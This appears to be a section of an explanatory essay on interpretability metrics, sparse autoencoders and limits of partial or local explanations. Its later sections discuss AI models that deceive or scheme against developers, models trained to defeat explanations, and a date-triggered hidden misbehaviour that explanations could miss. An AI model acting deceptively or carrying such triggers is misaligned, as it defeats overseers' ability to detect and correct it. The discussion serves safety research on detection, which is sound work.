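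### What the percentages measure

Researchers test an explanation by replacing part of the network with the explanation's prediction for that part and measuring how much the loss rises. A language model's loss is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so a model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right next word a probability of about 1 in 7, and a model with a loss of 3 gives it about 1 in 20.

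Suppose the original network has a loss of 2, and the loss is 3 with the explanation in place. If we wreck the network by setting all the activity in one layer to zero, the loss is 13. "Loss recovered" is the share of this damage that the explanation avoids:

(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91%.

Shlegeris objected that an explanation can score very well on such a measure without covering any of the parts that make a model smart. He said that, by a similar measure, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4. The score also depends heavily on the baseline, as some invented figures show.

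| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Score of an explanation with a loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A wrecked network | 13 | 91% |
| Guessing from how common each word is | 7 | 80% |
| A weaker language model | 3 | 0% |

Nanda suggested using GPT-2 as the baseline for explanations of GPT-4. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the score, and that we would still have to decide how high it should be.

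Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a more natural scale. We divide the compute needed to train a model to a loss of 3 by the compute used to train the original. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly towards the end, so an explanation that raises the loss only a little can lose the benefit of most of the training.

### From one layer of GPT-4 to a whole small model

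The two measures can give very different results for the same explanation. The clearest example involves a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary method that *Sparsify* relies on. If x is the list of numbers that makes up the activity at one point in a network, the autoencoder calculates

z = TopK(E(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b,

where E and D are tables of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers. E gives every item in the dictionary a score, and TopK keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero. D holds a list of numbers for each item, and the sum of these lists, weighted by the scores, is the reconstruction x̂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers hope that each item, or feature, will stand for something a person can recognise.

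Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on a late layer of GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Replacing the layer's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activity to zero. But the resulting loss was what one would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq later cited this as the best result he knew of, and guessed that the equivalent figure for most sparse autoencoders was between 1 and 10%.

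Gao and colleagues prefer the compute measure, because zeroing a layer damages the network so much that even a very poor explanation looks good by comparison. Researchers still use the older measure. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports loss recovered against a zeroed layer.

The best recent result on the compute scale comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, who split the weights of their four-layer model into pieces and measured how well the model works when it runs on those pieces. The last column is calculated for comparison, assuming a wrecked network has a loss of 13.

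| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All the pieces at once | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| The needed pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.7% |
| Only the needed pieces | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.8% |
| Only the pieces with an importance score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 97.0% |

The 82% was measured with every piece running, so it doesn't show how well a short explanation would do. With only the roughly 205 pieces that the method marks as needed at each position, the model does as well as the original did after about an eighth of its training. That is close to the figure for GPT-4, but Gao and colleagues replaced the activity in a single layer, while Bushnaq and colleagues split up all four layers of their model. The comparison is loose because the models differ so much in size, and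 Bushnaq and colleagues add that it assumes developers trained both about equally efficiently.

The compute measure may be too severe near the top of the scale. A rise in loss of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute because the model was hardly improving by the end of its training, and a person talking to the two versions might not notice the difference. Nanda also suspected that the test itself causes part of any loss in performance, since replacing one part of a network gives the later parts activity unlike any they received in training. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this when the explanation might be wrong. Greenblatt was willing to let researchers retrain the rest of the network around the explanation, which could remove some of the damage that errors in the explanation didn't cause.

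### Recovering performance without understanding it

Neither measure tests whether anyone understands the parts. Gao and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activity its own item, which would be another lookup table. Similarly, Shlegeris points out that when a few parts account for most of a network's behaviour, someone still has to describe correctly what those parts do.

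Descriptions of single parts have done much worse than the high scores for whole networks suggest. Nanda's best example in 2023 was an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words from earlier in the text. When researchers restricted the head to roughly this job, it kept 77% of its effect on the loss. Under a more specific account of how the head does the job, it kept only 30 to 40%. Shlegeris didn't consider that a complete explanation. He was also wary of labels such as "the French neuron", because a neuron that is active only on French text could be doing something inexplicable with that text.

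In a comment on the dialogue, Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty measurements, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever the measurements specify. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" that could reconstruct the activity well. But the drawing procedure doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the measurements by hand to those of a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, and an explanation based on known animals couldn't predict it. Another commenter replied that language models do so many unrelated things that a sparse dictionary suits them better than it suits this network.

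### The case for explaining only a part

Sharkey argued for partial explanation in reply to Greenblatt's estimate of a ten-terabyte manual. He said the accuracy we need depends on what we want to do. To check a model for deception, we might only have to identify the parts responsible and detect when they are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001% of the network. A method that must stay reliable through further training might require explaining nearly all of it. He offered these numbers as illustrations, but explaining only 0.0001% would reduce Greenblatt's manual from ten million books to ten.

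Nanda had moved further in this direction by July 2025, when he told Wiblin in an interview that he no longer hoped to reverse engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many for AI safety. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), he and others now propose that researchers judge a method by its results on test tasks where success would mean progress towards their final goal, instead of by how well it reconstructs a network's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the opposing, "ambitious" view that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures or deception in future systems.

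A possible compromise is to test explanations on tasks that weaker models fail. Greenblatt gave the example of a set of programming problems where GPT-4 might solve 50% and GPT-3.5 might solve 20%. An explanation good enough to solve 40% would have to include something that GPT-3.5 lacks, even if it covered nothing else. Shlegeris proposed adding an explanation of a large model to a small one and checking whether the small model could get 80% of the way to the large one's performance. Such a test would directly address their objection to high scores, but Greenblatt expected passing it to be about as hard as explaining 98% of performance on ordinary text, because writing programs draws on so much of the model.

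Sharkey's view is consistent with Suzuki and Wang's advice to explain only what matters for a given use. They would also accept an explanation of a simpler substitute model. But their theorem does not guarantee that a partial explanation is reliable about the part it covers.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

We could also start by explaining what a model does with a single prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues did this when they traced how their model chooses a pronoun. They hope to combine such explanations, first into accounts of narrow tasks like closing brackets and eventually into an account of the whole model.

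For this to work, the explanations have to be compatible. Suppose one set of pieces, S<sub>1</sub>, is enough for the birthday network to answer correctly for Anna, and another set, S<sub>2</sub>, is enough for Boris. The network should still get both dates right when it runs with both sets. If adding Boris's pieces makes Anna's answer wrong, at least one explanation has left out something about how the pieces affect each other. This is another reason why Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when unneeded pieces are left in. They add in a post about the method that their tests cast some doubt on the small subnetworks that other methods have found.

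Even if the explanations do combine, explanations for a few hundred names would cover only the shared steps for finding an entry. We would need explanations for all million names to cover the dates.

Many commercial and legal uses of explanation also concern single decisions, but they use methods that look only at inputs and outputs. For a rejected loan application, a counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that the model would have approved. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below $30,000", and the share of applications fitting the rule that get the same result. SHAP divides the credit for a decision among the inputs, and a gradient shows how quickly the output changes with a small change in each input. Suzuki and Wang think their theorem justifies the direction of such methods, since none of them is meant to be completely faithful.

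Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, tested whether such an explanation tells us anything new about a model's other decisions. For the loan, their definition works like this:

1. Start with all the models that the applicant considers possible.
2. Keep those that would make the same decision about this application.
3. Of these, keep only the ones for which the explanation would also be correct.
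4. Pick a random sample of other applications. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that the models left after step 3 allow fewer patterns of decisions on the sample than those left after step 2.

Günther and colleagues prove that all four methods fail even this weak requirement when the model could be arbitrarily complicated. Take decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If a tree can contain any number of questions, then for any pattern of decisions on the sample, some tree produces that pattern, rejects the applicant and approves the counterfactual application. An applicant who learns that $2,000 more income would have been enough can't conclude that $2,001 would be. More explanations don't help, because a sufficiently complicated tree can fit them all and still make any decisions about everyone else.

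The explanations become informative if the applicant knows that the model is simple, for instance that the tree uses at most ten questions. A gradient becomes informative if there is a known limit on how fast it can change. Two kinds of explanation are informative even for very complicated models: a counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest approved case, and an anchor without exceptions. Each determines the model's decision for a whole region of applications instead of a single point. In practice, programs usually find counterfactuals by a rough search that can't rule out a closer one.

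These results cover only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Someone who had seen a thousand consistent explanations could reasonably expect the next case to be similar, but Günther and colleagues leave this kind of inference to future work. Their proofs apply to tabular data, such as loan applications, and not to language models or to explanations based on a network's internal workings. Still, the same difficulty arises when we trace a single prompt through a language model, because we can learn about other prompts from the trace only if we have reason to think the model handles them in the same way.

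Günther and colleagues think uninformative explanations can still serve as rough guides for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They object to relying on them in safety-critical or legal settings.

### What the omitted part may contain

Sharkey's ten books would save a lot of writing if we knew which ten we needed. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could explain the parts relevant to safety to a standard of 98% without understanding the other parts they interact with. Finding the relevant parts also takes work, and the rule that selects them can be long, as it can for any explanation that covers only some inputs. We could collect examples of deception and look for the parts that are active in all of them, but Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can use different neurons for the same fact when a question is formatted differently. If deception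 works like this, the parts a model uses to lie in conversation might not be the ones it uses to hide a flaw in a program.

An explanation can score very high and still miss a rare failure. Suppose a model makes one harmful prediction in a million, and our explanation misses it so badly that the loss on that prediction rises by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, a thousandth of the smallest rise that Bushnaq and colleagues report. Raising the required score from 90% to 99% wouldn't reveal such a failure. Nanda agreed that a plan to list every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one would need something like 99.9%, and he was pessimistic about such plans.

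Greenblatt thought that even 100% coverage might not be enough to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The explanation could be a huge program whose variables each make sense but interact in ways nobody has foreseen. He therefore doubted that interpretability would ever shift his odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. One alternative is to rule out bad behaviour without understanding most of the model, as people can to some extent when a model writes out its reasoning. Greenblatt wanted researchers to test this but saw no particular reason to expect a partial explanation to include the dangerous part.

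Finding deception is easier than ruling it out, because finding it takes only one clear example. Oliver Habryka, who moderated the dialogue, suggested asking a model innocent questions and watching for activity related to deception or murder. Greenblatt agreed that this was worth doing but thought a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity, would work better. Shlegeris thought just asking the model questions was reasonably likely to work. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that being able to read a concept from a model's activity, as a probe does, doesn't prove that the model uses it.

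These methods are also hard to test in advance. Researchers can train a model to be deceptive and see whether a partial explanation exposes it. Shlegeris pointed out that if they are limited to simple kinds of training, the deception may be much easier to find than deception that arises naturally. With no limit on method, they can train the model specifically to defeat the explanation, which may make the test too hard.

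### Which purposes can do without the facts

Whether an explanation may omit stored facts depends on what someone will do with it.

| Purpose | Can the explanation omit stored facts? |
|---|---|
| Learning how a network finds a fact | Yes |
| Tracing a known fault | Usually, unless a false fact is the cause |
| Correcting one fact | Yes, apart from that fact, its copies and whatever depends on it |
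| Predicting every answer without running the network | No |
| Checking whether a network knows something dangerous | No, because the facts are what we are looking for |
| Ruling out hidden misbehaviour | Only if the facts can't trigger it |

For the first three purposes, we can usually check the result directly. If we think we have found the cause of a fault, we can remove it and see whether the fault disappears and whether anything else changes. Someone who needs to predict individual answers can query the network for the facts missing from the explanation, if they have access to it.

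Hidden misbehaviour is the hardest case because it can depend on a stored fact. For example, a model might behave well until a particular date appears in its input. Specifying that date takes about 15 bits, no more than a birthday, and an explanation that treated all the dates in the network as data would leave it out. Before omitting these dates, we would have to show that the network only reports them and never uses one to decide how to behave.
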